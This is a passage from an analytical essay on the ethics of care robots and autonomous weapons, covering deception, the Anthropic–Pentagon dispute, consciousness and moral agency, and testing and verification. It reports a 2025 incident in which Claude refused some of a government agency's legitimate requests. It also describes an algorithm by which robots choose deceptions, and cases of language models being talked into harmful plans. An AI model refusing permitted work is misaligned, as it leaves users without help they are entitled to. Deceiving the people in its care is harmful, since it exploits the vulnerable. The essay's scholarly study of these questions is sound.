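| Corridor searched | True value to the searcher | Value the tracks suggest |
|---|---|---|
| Left | 10 | −10 |
| Centre | −10 | 10 |
| Right | −10 | −10 |

To choose a deception, the program first selects a false belief to give the searcher. It lowers the apparent value of the choice that would hurt the robot most and raises that of the others. It then picks the false signal most likely to produce that belief, using a model of what this particular person can do and wants. A more detailed model can therefore make the deception more effective, and a care robot may have a very detailed model of a resident.

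The laws of war allow tricks such as false tracks and decoys, but they forbid killing or capturing an enemy by pretending to surrender. The program doesn't make this distinction. If a white flag were one of its possible signals, the program might choose it first, because soldiers have learned to respect white flags. A governor would have to remove such signals from the list.

Arkin and colleagues suggest that people with Alzheimer's disease may need to be deceived to receive proper treatment, so a robot might have to deceive someone to act morally. They also call for public discussion of what rules should limit the designers of deceptive robots.

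But the two conditions, conflict and dependence, don't identify the people who might need deceiving. Suppose a robot's goal is to get residents to take their pills. Any resident who refuses is in conflict with the robot, which depends on her to swallow the pill. Both conditions hold for a competent woman who has thought carefully about her refusal and for a man who believes the pill is poison. A robot that treated them as sufficient grounds for deception could lie to anyone whose refusal it ought to respect.

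Before an eldercare robot lies to someone, it should at least have confirmation that the person lacks the capacity to make the decision involved, that honest approaches have failed, and that the person's clinician and legal representative have approved the specific lie. The robot can often avoid lying. If a widow with dementia asks when her husband will be home, it can ask her to talk about him.

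### Pretended affection

Robert and Linda Sparrow argued in 2006 that care robots can deceive people just by seeming to care about them. A resident who thinks the robotic seal Paro is glad to see her is mistaken, and much of her comfort may depend on the mistake. Wagner and Arkin's definition of deception includes this case because it covers unintentional deception. The company that sells the robot also benefits when residents become attached to it.

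Many people know a companion robot is a machine and enjoy its company anyway, just as they can cry at a film without believing it. The robot arguably doesn't deceive them, but a person with dementia may believe that Paro, a robot seal, is alive. A companion that runs on a language model can mislead people more directly by saying that it missed them.

Designers can make eldercare robots warm without deceiving residents. A robot can speak gently and remember the names of a resident's grandchildren without claiming to feel anything. It should not keep her talking by saying it is lonely, and if she asks whether it loves her, it should tell her the truth kindly.

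The purpose of a robot's lie seems to affect whether people accept it. Andres Rosero and colleagues (2024) asked 498 people about robots that deceived someone. Participants were most accepting of a robot that told a woman with Alzheimer's that her late husband would be home soon, and least accepting of a cleaning robot that secretly filmed people. They disapproved more of a robot that pretended to feel pain than of the one that lied to the woman. This supports the worry about pretended feelings, but the participants were not specifically older people or caregivers.

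Studies of lying in dementia care mostly concern human carers. In a small interview study published in 2011, Day and colleagues found that people with dementia considered lies acceptable when they were in the person's best interests, though it mattered whether the person realised that someone was lying. An earlier British survey by James and colleagues found that care staff commonly lied to residents. The staff's behaviour is weaker evidence that lying is right, because a lie can also make their work easier. It would be better to ask people early in their dementia which lies, if any, they would accept from a robot, and to record their answers.

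### Anthropic and the Pentagon

The people a weapon might kill have no say in how it behaves, unlike a resident who chooses her care robot's settings. The government that uses the weapon and the companies that supply it decide instead. In 2026, a dispute over who sets the limits went to court.

Anthropic makes Claude, a language model that US defence and intelligence agencies have used since 2024. *Order on Cross Motions for Summary Judgment* (2026), from the U.S. District Court for the Northern District of California, recounts how Anthropic's dispute with the Pentagon began. Anthropic's terms for the Pentagon had always prohibited lethal autonomous warfare and mass surveillance of Americans. In autumn 2025, the Pentagon told the company to allow "all lawful uses". Anthropic dropped most of its restrictions but kept these two. On 24 February 2026, Secretary of War Pete Hegseth gave the company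 three days to agree.

Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, refused to supply AI models for fully autonomous weapons. In *Statement from Dario Amodei on our discussions with the Department of War* (2026), he accepted that the Pentagon, not private companies, makes military decisions, and that such weapons may prove critical to national defence. But he considered today's models too unreliable to power them, and added that, without proper oversight, the weapons could not be relied on to exercise judgement as trained troops do.

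Hegseth accused Anthropic of trying to seize "veto power over the operational decisions of the United States military". He designated the company a supply chain risk under two laws, and President Trump ordered federal agencies to stop using its products. The America First Policy Institute filed a brief supporting the government. Joel Thayer of the institute argues that a company may decline the government's business but can't expect to become part of military systems while "reserving a private veto over lawful operations".

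This resembles the argument against a robot that second-guesses lawful orders, but a supplier that limits what it sells differs from a machine that refuses mid-mission. According to the California order, Anthropic's limits were purely contractual. The company could not see the military's prompts, and it could not alter or shut down a model once the military had deployed it.

A 2025 incident at the Centers for Disease Control and Prevention is better evidence for the Pentagon's worry about refusals. The commercial version of Claude refused some of the agency's requests, and Anthropic worked with the government to fix the problem. The military uses a different version and tests each model before deployment, which should catch many such refusals, though probably not all.

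The two sides also disagreed about overrides. Emil Michael, the under secretary who negotiated for the Pentagon, said that Anthropic had offered exceptions to its limits but that officials would have to call the company in real time to get them. The Pentagon had good reason to dislike this, because a company employee on the phone would know much less about the battle than the operator who handles overrides in Arkin's design. The court found no evidence that Anthropic had sought any control over operations beyond its usage policy.

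The courts have disagreed about the two designations. On 27 August, Judge Rita Lin in San Francisco struck down one of them, ruling that the government had unlawfully retaliated against Anthropic for its criticism. On 25 September, the federal appeals court in Washington upheld the other by two votes to one in *Anthropic PBC v. United States Department of War* (D.C. Circuit, 2026), which concerns a 2018 law on supply chain security. The majority was concerned about "overly constrained AI models shutting down unexpectedly" and causing important operations to fail (Reuters, *US appeals court upholds Pentagon's blacklisting of Anthropic*, 2026).

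Bloomberg Government's *Appeals Court Skeptical Anthropic Can Block US Supply-Risk Label* reports that one of the two judges in the majority called the model "a fundamental black box" at the hearing in May. Unpredictability is a good reason to be cautious about putting any language model in a weapon, and it is close to Anthropic's own reason for refusing. It is a weaker reason to single out Claude, since the government conceded in the California case that Claude was no riskier than any other black-box model.

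On 13 October, Anthropic asked the full appeals court to rehear the case. Law360's *Anthropic Urges DC Circ. To Revisit Defense Supply Risk Ban* summarises the company's argument that the ruling leaves companies open to punishment for refusing Pentagon demands. In *Why Anthropic Is Asking for a Rehearing En Banc*, Frazier (2026) criticised the majority for relying on a dictionary for key parts of its decision when Congress's words pointed to different threats. The case was still open in November, according to the Civil Rights Litigation Clearinghouse's *Anthropic PBC v. United States Department of War*. On 20 November, Morse (2026) predicted in *The D.C. Circuit Curbed Pro-executive Panels Before. Is Anthropic’s Case Next?* that the full court would probably agree to rehear it.

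The Congressional Research Service's *Pentagon-Anthropic Dispute over Autonomous Weapon Systems* notes that some lawmakers want Congress itself to set the rules for military AI. Anthropic's terms could limit only the use of Claude, but a law could apply to all of the Pentagon's suppliers. Hegseth had told the company that there were many others and that they had never raised Anthropic's concerns.

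## Whether acting well requires consciousness

Amodei objected to fully autonomous weapons partly because, without proper oversight, nobody could rely on them to exercise judgement as trained troops do. Better software might answer that objection, but some philosophers think no software could, because moral judgement depends on phenomenal consciousness, or felt experience, such as what it is like to be in pain. Nobody has shown that today's robots have such experience.

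### Three questions about the same act

Suppose a resident refuses a vitamin pill and her care robot leaves her alone. The robot has done the right thing, but if it left only because its battery was low, its reason had nothing to do with her. If it had pestered her until she cried, someone would have been at fault, but it is not obvious that the robot could be.

There are three separate questions about a system that feels nothing: whether it can do the right thing, whether it can do so for the right reasons, and whether it can be responsible for what it does. People, too, can meet one of these conditions without meeting another. A shopkeeper who gives the correct change only to protect his business does the right thing, but not because it is honest. A toddler can share a biscuit out of kindness, yet nobody holds her responsible when she doesn't.

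Philosophers call a being a moral agent if it can act for moral reasons and bear responsibility for what it does. A robot that is not a moral agent could still do the right thing every time, unless lacking the capacities for moral agency also makes it less competent.

People can also rely on something without trusting it the way they trust a person. The philosopher Annette Baier gave the example of Immanuel Kant's neighbours, who used his regular habits as a clock. If he had slept in one day, they might have been disappointed, but he would not have betrayed them. A resident can similarly rely on a robot to bring her pills at eight. If she trusts her nurse, she also expects the nurse to care whether she gets them, and could feel betrayed if the nurse forgot out of indifference.

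In a US Army Research Laboratory report, *Tracing Moral Agency in Robot Behavior*, St Amant, Brewer and Fields (2018) imagine a man called John who knows right from wrong but is incapable of caring about anything. They think people would worry about John even if he had always been a model citizen. Part of the worry is that he may behave well only because he fears prison, and so may stop when nobody is watching. Engineers can check a robot for the same problem by finding out what its good behaviour depends on. But even if John were certain to behave well, a resident might not want him as her carer, because he would not care what happened to her.

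### Whether competence needs feeling

Orwell spared an enemy soldier who was holding up his trousers, though no rule required him to. He wrote that such a man is "visibly a fellow-creature" and that you don't feel like shooting at him. He recognized what mattered through a feeling. If moral perception generally works like this, a robot without feelings will miss morally important things in situations its designers did not foresee.

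Véliz (2021), in *Moral zombies*, makes this argument about algorithms in general. In philosophy, a zombie is an imaginary being that behaves exactly like a person but has no experiences. Véliz considers algorithms limited zombies because they now make some of the decisions people used to make but feel nothing. Before people act, they often imagine the result. They picture someone's pain, remember their own and flinch. Véliz says the capacity for pleasure and pain gives people an "internal moral lab".

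Véliz argues that a robot that cannot feel can only follow proxies for what matters. A programmer might tell it not to make anyone cry, as a proxy for not causing suffering. The robot would then refuse to vaccinate a child. The programmer can add an exception for vaccinations, but eventually a case will arise that no exception covers. Moor thought researchers could build explicit ethical agents, which work out answers from principles, without making them conscious. Véliz thinks this is impossible, because only a being that feels could identify moral problems and respond well to them.

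Bad proxies are dangerous. In AIREC's comparison training, for example, they led controllers to throw a simulated person overhead. The team avoided this by designing a better reward, without giving the robot any feelings.

The philosophers Duncan Purves, Ryan Jenkins and Bradley Strawser have a related argument against autonomous weapons. A blog post, Philosophical Disquisitions' *Should we stop killer robots?* (2015), sets it out in three steps:

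1. A machine can exercise moral judgement only if someone can reduce moral judgement to a complete list of principles.
2. Nobody can do this.
3. Therefore, a machine cannot exercise moral judgement.

The second step draws on the philosopher John McDowell, who argued that however carefully someone drew up a moral code, applying it mechanically would eventually give a result that seemed wrong. The rule that could make Nao chat to a woman with chest pain is a small example.

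The first step is weaker because, as Philosophical Disquisitions points out, a machine can learn from many examples instead of following principles a programmer wrote. Language models learn in roughly this way, and they can recognise that a crying child may still need a vaccination without anyone writing an exception for that case. Semler (2025), in *Moral Agency without Consciousness*, adds that codifying morality is a problem about how engineers program machines. People make moral judgements without a complete code, and a machine that felt nothing might do so too.

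Purves and colleagues accept that a weapon could be better than a soldier at finding the right target and firing at the right moment. Philosophical Disquisitions describes a hypothetical soldier with sound moral judgement who chooses the wrong target 20 per cent of the time, and a weapon with no moral judgement that does so 5 per cent of the time. Over 1,000 attacks, the soldier would make 150 more mistakes than the weapon, which is hard to justify on the grounds that the soldier understood morality.

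But the weapon's 5 per cent error rate might apply only in familiar conditions. Suppose that it rises to 40 per cent in situations unlike the weapon's training, while the soldier's stays at 20 per cent. The weapon would then make more mistakes overall than the soldier if more than about 43 per cent of its attacks took place in unfamiliar situations. Véliz's argument is a reason to expect such a rise, but only testing can show whether it happens and how large it is.

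### Which decisions might need experience

Wallach, Allen and Franklin (2011), in *Consciousness and Ethics*, think some moral decisions need more abilities than others. A robot in a narrow setting can often act acceptably by applying rules to the information it has. In a more complex setting, it must also notice that a situation raises a moral question, pick out the relevant facts, decide whether it knows enough and judge what other people intend, all before it is too late to act.

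They propose that consciousness helps with most of these tasks, but they mean something a computer could have. Their example is LIDA, a software model of human thought based on the psychologist Bernard Baars's theory that different processes in the brain compete for attention. Suppose a care robot using LIDA is on its way to charge its battery when it passes a woman holding her side:

1. Many small programs search the robot's picture of the scene. One picks out her posture and another her tense expression.
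2. These programs join forces and compete for attention with others, such as one reporting the low battery.
3. The winning group's information goes to the whole system, which uses it to choose a response.
4. If the robot proposes to carry on to the charger, a stored rule about people in pain can raise an objection. The robot might then propose asking her what is wrong.
5. This continues until no objection remains or time runs out.

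The LIDA model runs through five to ten cycles of attention and response each second, and this process does not require feeling anything. It is closer to what philosophers call access consciousness, in which information is available for reasoning, memory and action. LIDA therefore does not support the claim that a robot must feel pain to respond to it. It also does not show that a robot without feelings would respond well, because nobody had fully built the model.

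Wallach and colleagues think that some, but not all, kinds of moral decision require empathy with other people's suffering. The philosopher Steve Torrance argues that nothing can be a moral agent without empathy. On what he calls the organic view, only living organisms can be genuinely conscious, so artificial humanoids are unlikely to have the empathy that moral agency requires. Even if he is right, a robot might still work out from someone's face and movements that they are in pain. Wallach and colleagues call this "deductive empathy", and it may be all the robot needs to fetch a nurse.

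### Evidence from people who lack some feelings

Psychologists distinguish cognitive empathy (working out what someone else feels) from affective empathy (feeling it with them). Psychopaths are often good at cognitive empathy but poor at affective empathy. They can say what other people consider wrong, but they show little guilt or sympathy. Véliz takes this as evidence that intelligence without moral feeling is not enough for morality.

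Semler offers other explanations for how psychopaths behave. Psychopaths may understand morality but not be motivated to follow it, which would make them bad moral agents rather than a different kind of being. They also have trouble controlling their behaviour in general, and this might explain their conduct better than a lack of empathy does.

Psychopaths are a poor model for robots for another reason. A psychopath may want money, excitement or power, and has little concern for others to restrain him. A robot need not have these desires, but it could still do harm if its makers gave it a bad goal, such as getting every resident to swallow her pills. They therefore have to build concern for people into its goals. Psychopathy shows that leaving out this concern is dangerous, but it doesn't show that a robot must feel it.

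People who cannot feel pain offer a more direct test. Nicolas Danziger and colleagues reported in 2006 that a small group of people born unable to feel pain could judge someone's pain from a facial expression about as well as other people could. But when they watched videos of painful accidents without seeing or hearing the victim's reaction, they rated the pain much lower than other people did. This gives Véliz some support, because experience seems to help when there are few outward signs. However, these people had other feelings to draw on, and a robot could learn from thousands of patients' reports how much an injury hurts.

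Feelings also help people decide quickly. The philosopher Neil Levy describes them as positive or negative signals that rule out most options and favour some of the rest. A nurse who feels uneasy about a patient doesn't need to consider every possible illness before she checks on him. Madva (2019) argues in *Equal Rights for Zombies?* that search engines and news feeds already narrow down options in a similar way without feeling anything. Arkin's guilt variable is another substitute for feeling, though a crude one, since it only takes away weapons.

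In *Can a Robot Pursue the Good?*, DeBaets (2014) argues that a robot could have enough empathy to be a moral agent if it recognised that others have needs of their own. It could measure stress, tone of voice and body language to decide when someone needed help. She warns that such a robot might interpret situations too literally or get stuck when its priorities conflicted.

These signs are hard to measure accurately, as Pettinati and Arkin's test with students showed, but having feelings would not have fixed the software's technical faults. Feelings do not guarantee accuracy in people either, since experienced caregivers misjudge patients whose faces are blank because of Parkinson's disease.

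### Whether a robot could act for moral reasons

Semler argues that a robot could have reasons of its own without having experiences. She imagines engineers giving a robot every relevant capacity except consciousness, and considers four things it would need to be a moral agent.

To act well, a robot must be able to act intentionally. On the standard account, an action is intentional if a person's beliefs, desires and intentions cause it in the right way. Semler gives examples of beliefs and desires that aren't felt. A woman packs her passport for Zurich partly because she believes that Switzerland is a country, but having this belief doesn't feel like anything. A teacher can want a marker without feeling a longing for it. Some philosophers object that to desire something is to enjoy getting it or to look forward to it with pleasure. Semler replies that pleasure at getting something is an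 effect of satisfying the desire, so it cannot be the desire itself. This reply is less convincing about looking forward to something, which happens before the desire is satisfied. Her examples also come from people who are conscious in other ways, and an unfelt belief may be possible only in a mind that feels something else.

The robot also needs moral concepts, such as pain and wrongness. The philosopher Raffaele Rodogno compares a being without moral emotions to a blind person who can identify colours with a device but does not fully grasp how colours affect people's moods. Semler thinks this sets too high a standard. A blind person still has the concept of red, and she can learn that blue tends to calm people. A robot could know that people in pain want the pain to stop, how pain changes their behaviour and why causing it is usually wrong. That knowledge is enough for it to stop a lift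 that is hurting someone.

Responding to moral reasons means noticing what is morally relevant, treating it as a reason, and changing a decision because of it. Suppose a robot is pushing a linen trolley towards a resident who has fallen in the corridor. It must notice her, count the risk to her as a reason to stop, and stop for that reason, which means it would have kept going if she hadn't been there.

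Véliz objects that a being can respond to reasons only if it feels moved by them. She says that people can reprogram an algorithm but can't persuade it with good reasons, and that a killer robot could never become a pacifist after thinking about what it does. Semler replies that people sometimes follow their reasoning without strong feeling, or against their feelings, and nobody calls them unresponsive to reasons.

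Véliz's point about persuasion also fits language models less well than it fit the software of 2021. If a resident tells a robot run by a language model that her pill makes her dizzy, the robot may change its plan. But people can also talk these models into harmful plans, as Nakao and Takemoto's hospital test showed. A robot that properly responded to moral reasons would change its plan when a relevant fact changed, but not when someone reworded a cruel request. The language models in that test met this standard only some of the time.

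Finally, the robot needs to understand why an action is right or wrong. Semler breaks this understanding into abilities listed by the philosopher Alison Hills, none of which obviously requires feeling. Suppose a nurse explains that the robot must report a missed dose of heart medication because the patient could die without it. A robot that understood this could put the explanation in its own words, draw the same conclusion from the same facts, supply the reason if told only the conclusion, and work out that it should also report a missed insulin injection.

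Véliz thinks a person who has never given birth can sympathise with a woman in labour because he has felt other pains, whereas a robot has no pain to start from. Semler answers that people often understand why something is bad without having felt anything similar. For example, someone who has felt only ordinary sadness doesn't know what depression is like, but can still understand that it is bad. People also know it is wrong to hurt an octopus, although they cannot imagine its suffering.

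This answer is weaker than Semler's others, because everyone in her examples has felt some kind of pain. She acknowledges that no known being has moral understanding without consciousness, which makes her claim partly speculative. She also accepts that feelings help people make moral decisions quickly and accurately. Her argument makes it plausible that a robot without feelings could be a moral agent, but engineers would have to find a substitute for the role feelings play in people.

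### Whether a weapon needs the right reasons

Purves, Jenkins and Strawser's second argument would apply even to a weapon that never chose an unlawful target. They imagine a racist who joins his country's army in a just war so that he can kill people from an ethnic group he hates. He obeys all the laws of war, but they expect most people to be uneasy about sending him. They expect similar unease about a sociopath who follows the rules without being moved by any moral reason. A tradition going back to Augustine requires people who fight to have the right intention. An autonomous weapon would resemble the sociopath because it cannot have such an intention.

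The racist is the more disturbing of the two, but he is also less like a robot. His hatred insults the people he kills and makes him likely to commit crimes when nobody is watching, whereas a weapon that feels nothing has no contempt for anyone. A cruise missile has no intentions either, but few people object to it for that reason, because the people who fire it do have intentions. Purves and colleagues see a difference, since an autonomous weapon, unlike a missile, would choose whom to kill. The people who launched the weapon would have a reason to attack the enemy, but perhaps no reason to kill the particular person it chose.

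They do not think this objection always settles the matter. They accept that a landmine that could tell soldiers from civilians would improve on an ordinary one by sparing civilians, even though it would not choose its victims for the right reasons. They also accept that the objection could be outweighed if autonomous weapons made far fewer mistakes than soldiers. In a later paper, *Autonomous Weapons Systems and the Moral Equality of Combatants*, Skerker, Purves and Jenkins concede that critics have struggled to explain why it should matter much to a combatant whether a machine or a person kills him.

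Purves and colleagues hoped to find an objection to autonomous weapons that would not also apply to other autonomous machines, such as driverless cars. Their objection concerns life-and-death decisions, so it should not apply to a care robot that fetches towels. It may apply to one that decides whether a missed dose is dangerous enough to wake a nurse. But a competent resident can agree to let a robot make this decision and can change her mind later, whereas an enemy soldier never agreed to let a weapon choose him as a target. The care robot is also meant to keep the resident alive. The objection is therefore at most a weak reason against using it.

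### Blame and apology

Himma, in *Artificial Agency, Consciousness, and the Criteria for Moral Agency*, ties moral agency to accountability. A moral agent must be able to choose freely and to know right from wrong, which includes having moral concepts, grasping basic principles, seeing which facts make a principle relevant and applying it correctly in clear cases. Himma thinks these conditions presuppose consciousness, though they don't mention it, because it makes sense to praise or censure only a being that can feel something like pride or shame.

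Levy disagrees. He points out that a philosophical zombie could do everything a person can, including think through a decision and control its actions. If these abilities make people responsible, they would make the zombie responsible too. Access consciousness would then be enough for responsibility, even without phenomenal consciousness.

Madva replies that this assumes what Levy needs to prove, because there may be things only a being with feelings can do. Following the philosopher P. F. Strawson, he connects responsibility with reactions such as gratitude, resentment and guilt. He imagines a friend, Zed, who has spells in which he behaves normally but feels nothing. Zed tearfully says he is sorry, and you later learn that he said it during one of these spells. Many people would feel cheated and want him to apologise again, and Madva doubts that the first attempt was an apology.

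Madva also imagines Vera, who behaves like everyone else but feels a warm glow when people blame her and a sting when they praise her. He thinks she would be less responsible than other people for acting badly. He admits that his case, like Levy's, depends on intuitions that the other side may not share. The general public seems to agree with him. In a 2015 study by Joshua Shepherd, participants tended to say that humanoid machines that acted just like people but felt nothing would not be morally responsible, while machines with feelings would be.

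Even if Levy's argument succeeded, it would not make any existing robot responsible, because today's robots can do far less than a person.

Véliz also has a practical objection to blaming robots. Locking one in a cell would be only for show, because it does not value its freedom, and might distract attention from the people who designed or deployed it. The Gradient's *Reasons to Punish Autonomous Robots* argues that military robots should be able to interpret human blame and respond to it. These views are compatible if the robot treats blame as information. When a commander tells a drone that it hit the wrong building, the drone should stop making similar attacks, whether or not it deserves the criticism and regardless of who should answer for the damage.

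Consciousness alone would not make robots easy to blame. St Amant and colleagues imagine investigators questioning a robot about something bad that was done. It might truthfully reply that it is only an exact copy of the robot that did it, or that it has had new software since then. If its decisions depended on servers around the world, it would also be unclear what counted as part of the robot. A person who did wrong last year is still the same person today, but a robot's maker can copy or replace everything that led to its decision.

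### If the robot could suffer

Jenkins and Purves argue that designers face a dilemma. A robot that is not conscious may lack capacities people need to make moral decisions, such as empathy. A conscious robot might have these capacities, but it might also have moral standing, and its makers could wrong it by creating it to do their bidding. Either way, they think it will be hard to program robots that reliably make good moral decisions.

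The problem is most obvious for armed robots. Arkin argues for them partly because they have no life to lose. If a robot could suffer and wanted to survive, a commander who sacrificed it would be sacrificing someone who had never volunteered. The robot might also become afraid, and fear is one of the human failings Arkin wanted to remove.

A conscious care robot would face less danger than a military robot, but it might still be miserable. It might hate answering the same question all day, or want to leave. A home that switched it off at night or erased its memory would need a better justification than convenience.

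Designers might try to make a conscious robot that enjoyed serving people. This would reduce its suffering, but it would not make the arrangement fair. If parents could raise a child to want only to be a servant, most people would think they had wronged her, however happy she was. The child would have developed other wishes if her parents had not interfered, while the robot might never have existed without its makers' plans. This difference weakens the comparison, but it doesn't give the makers permission to create any kind of servant they like.

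If Semler is right, the dilemma can be avoided, because a robot could have every capacity it needed for moral decisions and still be unable to suffer. Semler notes that such a robot might have duties to others without others having duties to it, which is true of no adult human. But it is hard to know whether a particular robot feels anything, especially if it has learned from human writing how people describe their feelings. The advantages of a conscious robot are uncertain and it could be seriously wronged, so designers have good reason not to try to build one.

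### What a lack of feeling changes in each role

The table separates what a robot has to do from what it could not add without feelings.

| Situation | What the robot has to do | What would be missing |
|---|---|---|
| An enemy soldier raises his hands | Recognise the surrender and hold fire | Mercy |
| An attack kills a family | Report the deaths and avoid repeating the mistake | Remorse |
| A woman stiffens during a lift | Notice, stop and ask her what is wrong | Sympathy |
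| A robot breaks a photograph of a resident's late husband | Tell her, and get someone to repair it | A sincere apology |
| A resident is grieving | Listen, answer sensibly and tell someone if she is in danger | A companion who is sorry for her loss |

In the military cases, the people at risk mainly need the robot to do what is in the middle column. A surrendering soldier is just as safe with a robot that holds fire because of a rule as with one that pities him, provided the rule works. The family's surviving relatives may reasonably also want someone to feel remorse and apologise, which the people who sent the robot can do but a machine that feels nothing cannot.

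Lack of feeling is more likely to make an armed robot unreliable when mercy depends on noticing something unusual, as it did when Orwell chose not to shoot a half-dressed enemy soldier. Language models have learned from many descriptions of pity, including Orwell's, and might flag a half-dressed man as a reason to pause, but they might miss the next odd sight that would have stopped a soldier. However, feelings such as fear and anger also make some soldiers shoot when they should not.

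A care robot faces a similar problem when someone hides her pain. An old woman who doesn't want to be a nuisance may say she is fine while holding on to the bed rail. A nurse who has had a bad back might guess the truth from her own experience. A robot would have to learn the signs from other patients, or know that this woman always denies being in pain. It could be better than the nurse at spotting some signs and worse at others. If lacking feelings makes either kind of robot less reliable, designers can look for the resulting mistakes.

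Sincerity matters more in care than in war. A resident may not mind that the robot lifting her feels nothing, and might even prefer that when she needs help using the toilet, but she may mind very much when she wants company. A robot that says it is sorry her husband has died may choose better words than her neighbour does, but it is not sorry. If she knows this and still likes talking to it, it has done her some good, but if she also wants to matter to someone, the robot cannot give her that, however well it behaves.

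A dying man may be physically safer with a robot that monitors his breathing and calls the nurse in time than with a daughter who falls asleep in the chair. He can rely on the robot for that and still want his daughter there.

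## How conduct in unforeseen situations can be tested

A family can rely on a robot to watch a dying man's breathing only if they have good evidence that it will call the nurse when needed, even in a situation its tests didn't cover. Testers cannot try every situation, so they have to estimate how well good conduct in the ones they tried predicts conduct in the rest.

### Why a good test record may not carry over

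Sensors fail, for example when dust covers a drone's camera or a blanket muffles a care robot's microphone. Sometimes the robot's categories don't fit what it finds. Software that sorts people into fighters and civilians may have no suitable category for a twelve-year-old carrying his father's ammunition. A robot that records each pill as accepted or refused has no category for a woman who takes a pill and later spits it into a tissue.

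People also adapt to the robot. A resident may learn over a few weeks that saying "later" makes it go away, and a nurse who trusts it may check on the resident less often. A one-day test would not reveal either change.

On a battlefield, the enemy is also looking for the robot's weaknesses. Suppose a drone mistakes any truck with a certain pattern on its roof for a civilian bus, and one truck in 10,000 has that pattern. A test with 1,000 randomly chosen trucks would miss the fault about nine times in ten, but an enemy who discovered it could paint the pattern on every truck. The enemy could also make the drone mistake a farmer's cart for a military target by leaving something on it that the software recognises as a mortar.

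At home, few people try to fool the robot, and much of the variety it faces comes from one person's decline. A woman who answers the door briskly at 78 may at 83 walk slowly, speak too quietly for the microphone and call the robot by her sister's name. The change on any one day is too small to look like a new situation. A robot that keeps updating what it treats as normal for her may never report the decline, but one that never updates it may raise an alarm every day.

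Military robots and eldercare robots therefore need different tests. A military robot needs testers who try to defeat it, and who try again whenever the enemy changes tactics. An eldercare robot needs repeated tests with the same person over several years, because a week with 200 residents would cover many kinds of people but very little of any one person's decline.

### What a run without failures shows

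A robot that has never failed in testing may still fail in use. If its chance of failing in each trial is *p*, its chance of getting through *n* independent trials without a failure is (1 − *p*)ⁿ. Cook (2010), in *Estimating the chances of something that hasn’t happened yet*, finds the highest plausible failure rate by setting this equal to 0.05:

(1 − p)ⁿ = 0.05

Taking logarithms gives *n* × ln(1 − *p*) = ln 0.05, which is about −3. When *p* is small, ln(1 − *p*) is close to −*p*, so *p* is about 3/*n*. The failure rate is therefore below about 3/*n*, with 95 per cent confidence.

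| Trials without a failure | Upper limit on the failure rate |
|---|---|
| 28 | 10.1% |
| 300 | 1% |
| 3,000 | 0.1% |
| 300,000 | 0.001%, or one in 100,000 |

The first row uses the exact equation, because the shortcut is meant for more than 30 trials. Eypasch, Lefering and colleagues (1995), in *Probability of adverse events that have not yet occurred*, recommended the shortcut to surgeons reporting series of operations without a death or complication. The method applies equally well to moral tests. Even if the ethicists had agreed with the Andersons' program on all 28 questions, they might still have disagreed on one in ten similar questions.

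Suppose a care home's robot gives 50 residents four reminders a day, or 200 in all. A failure rate of 10 per cent would mean 20 mishandled reminders a day, while one in 100,000 would mean fewer than one a year. To show that the rate was below one in 100,000, the robot would have to give about 300,000 reminders without a failure, which would take one home about four years or 50 similar homes a month. A single failure would raise the number required to about 474,000. An army could hardly stage 300,000 realistic attacks with real drones, so it would have to run most of them in simulation.

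*The Role of Informative Priors in Zero Numerator Problems* (Winkler, Smith and Fryback, 2002) states that the calculation assumes independent trials. Running the same simulated street 1,000 times with slightly different lighting is therefore much weaker evidence than running 1,000 different streets.

The trials must also resemble real use. Suppose a robot mishandles 0.1 per cent of ordinary reminders but 20 per cent of reminders to confused residents. If 1 per cent of the reminders in a trial go to confused residents, the robot will mishandle about 0.3 per cent overall. On a dementia ward where 30 per cent go to confused residents, it will mishandle about 6 per cent.

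Engineers who test driverless cars have the same problem. They can let a car drive many miles on ordinary roads, or stage the situations they expect to be dangerous. Zhao, Aghazadeh-Chakherlou and colleagues (2025), in *On the Need for a Statistical Foundation in Scenario-Based Testing*, found that neither method is always better. Staged tests are meant to find faults faster, but testers can calculate a failure rate from them only if they know how often each situation occurs in real use. Staged tests may also find faults that hardly matter. In a study of large IBM systems that Zhao and colleagues cite, more than 60 per cent of faults would each cause a failure only about once in 5,000 years of operation.

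A care home could reasonably delay fixing such a fault, unless the consequences would be severe. Fixing it is more urgent in a weapon, because an enemy who finds it can trigger it every day.

Testers also need to record what kind of failure occurred, because a care robot's failure could be an unnecessary call to a nurse or a person left on the floor. *The Impact of Operational-Data Fidelity when Assessing Safety-Critical Autonomous-Vehicle Software* (Salako and Muhammad, 2026) gives the example of a safety monitor that made four errors in 50,000 decisions: two needless interventions and two missed dangers. The paper shows that records that only count failures, without separating the two kinds, can lead assessors to dangerously overestimate the software's reliability, even when they try to use the records cautiously.

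Some mistakes are hard to recognise even afterwards. If a car brakes and no crash follows, testers have to reconstruct what would have happened otherwise to judge whether it needed to brake. If a drone holds fire on a man and he walks away, nobody may ever learn who he was. A care robot's alarms are easier to check, because the nurse it calls can see whether the resident has fallen.

### Proving what the program will choose

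Formal verification uses mathematics to establish what a program can do. In model checking, one form of formal verification, software examines every sequence of events that a model of the situation allows and looks for one that breaks a stated rule.

In *Ethical Choice in Unforeseen Circumstances*, Dennis, Fisher and colleagues applied this to a program that chooses plans for an unmanned civilian aircraft. If the aircraft's ordinary plans fail, a separate planner supplies new ones and labels each with the ethical concerns it might violate. The program uses a ranking of these concerns by seriousness to choose the plan whose worst violation is least serious. If plans tie, it compares their number of violations.

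In one example, an aircraft's brakes fail on a runway, and the program turns it left, which puts the aircraft and the runway lights at risk. Turning right would put the aircraft and a member of staff at risk, and going straight on could cause a collision with a crewed aircraft.

The team verified another example, in which a second aircraft flies towards the first and may appear or disappear at any time. The checker explored 54 states of the model and proved each property within 25 seconds. Together, the properties mean that if the program violates a concern, every other plan it could still try would violate a concern at least as serious.

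The proof assumes that the designers know every context the aircraft can be in, that only one context applies at a time, and that the ranking and the planner's labels are right. If the planner in the runway example failed to detect the member of staff, turning right would be labelled as endangering only the aircraft. The program would then turn towards the person, while still choosing the best plan according to its labels.

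The proof would not detect a bad ranking either. The paper's program listing for the runway example gives the ranks in reverse order, presumably by mistake. A program that used those ranks would head for the crewed aircraft, and a proof that it always followed its ranking would still succeed.

In a talk on this approach, Michael Fisher said that verifying a robot's decision-making component establishes "what it tries to do and why it decided to try". It does not establish what the robot does. Dennis and Fisher (2024) later argued that asking the people affected for their values does not guarantee that a machine ethics system is correct. They also noted that some dilemmas have no agreed solution, so there may be no right answer for a proof to check.

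Formal proofs are most useful for rules that require little perception. A care home would benefit from a proof that the language model in its robot can never cancel an alarm. A proof that a drone never attacks anything labelled as a hospital is less useful, because it protects hospitals only if the drone identifies targets accurately, as Arkin's team assumed.

### A robot that rescues others

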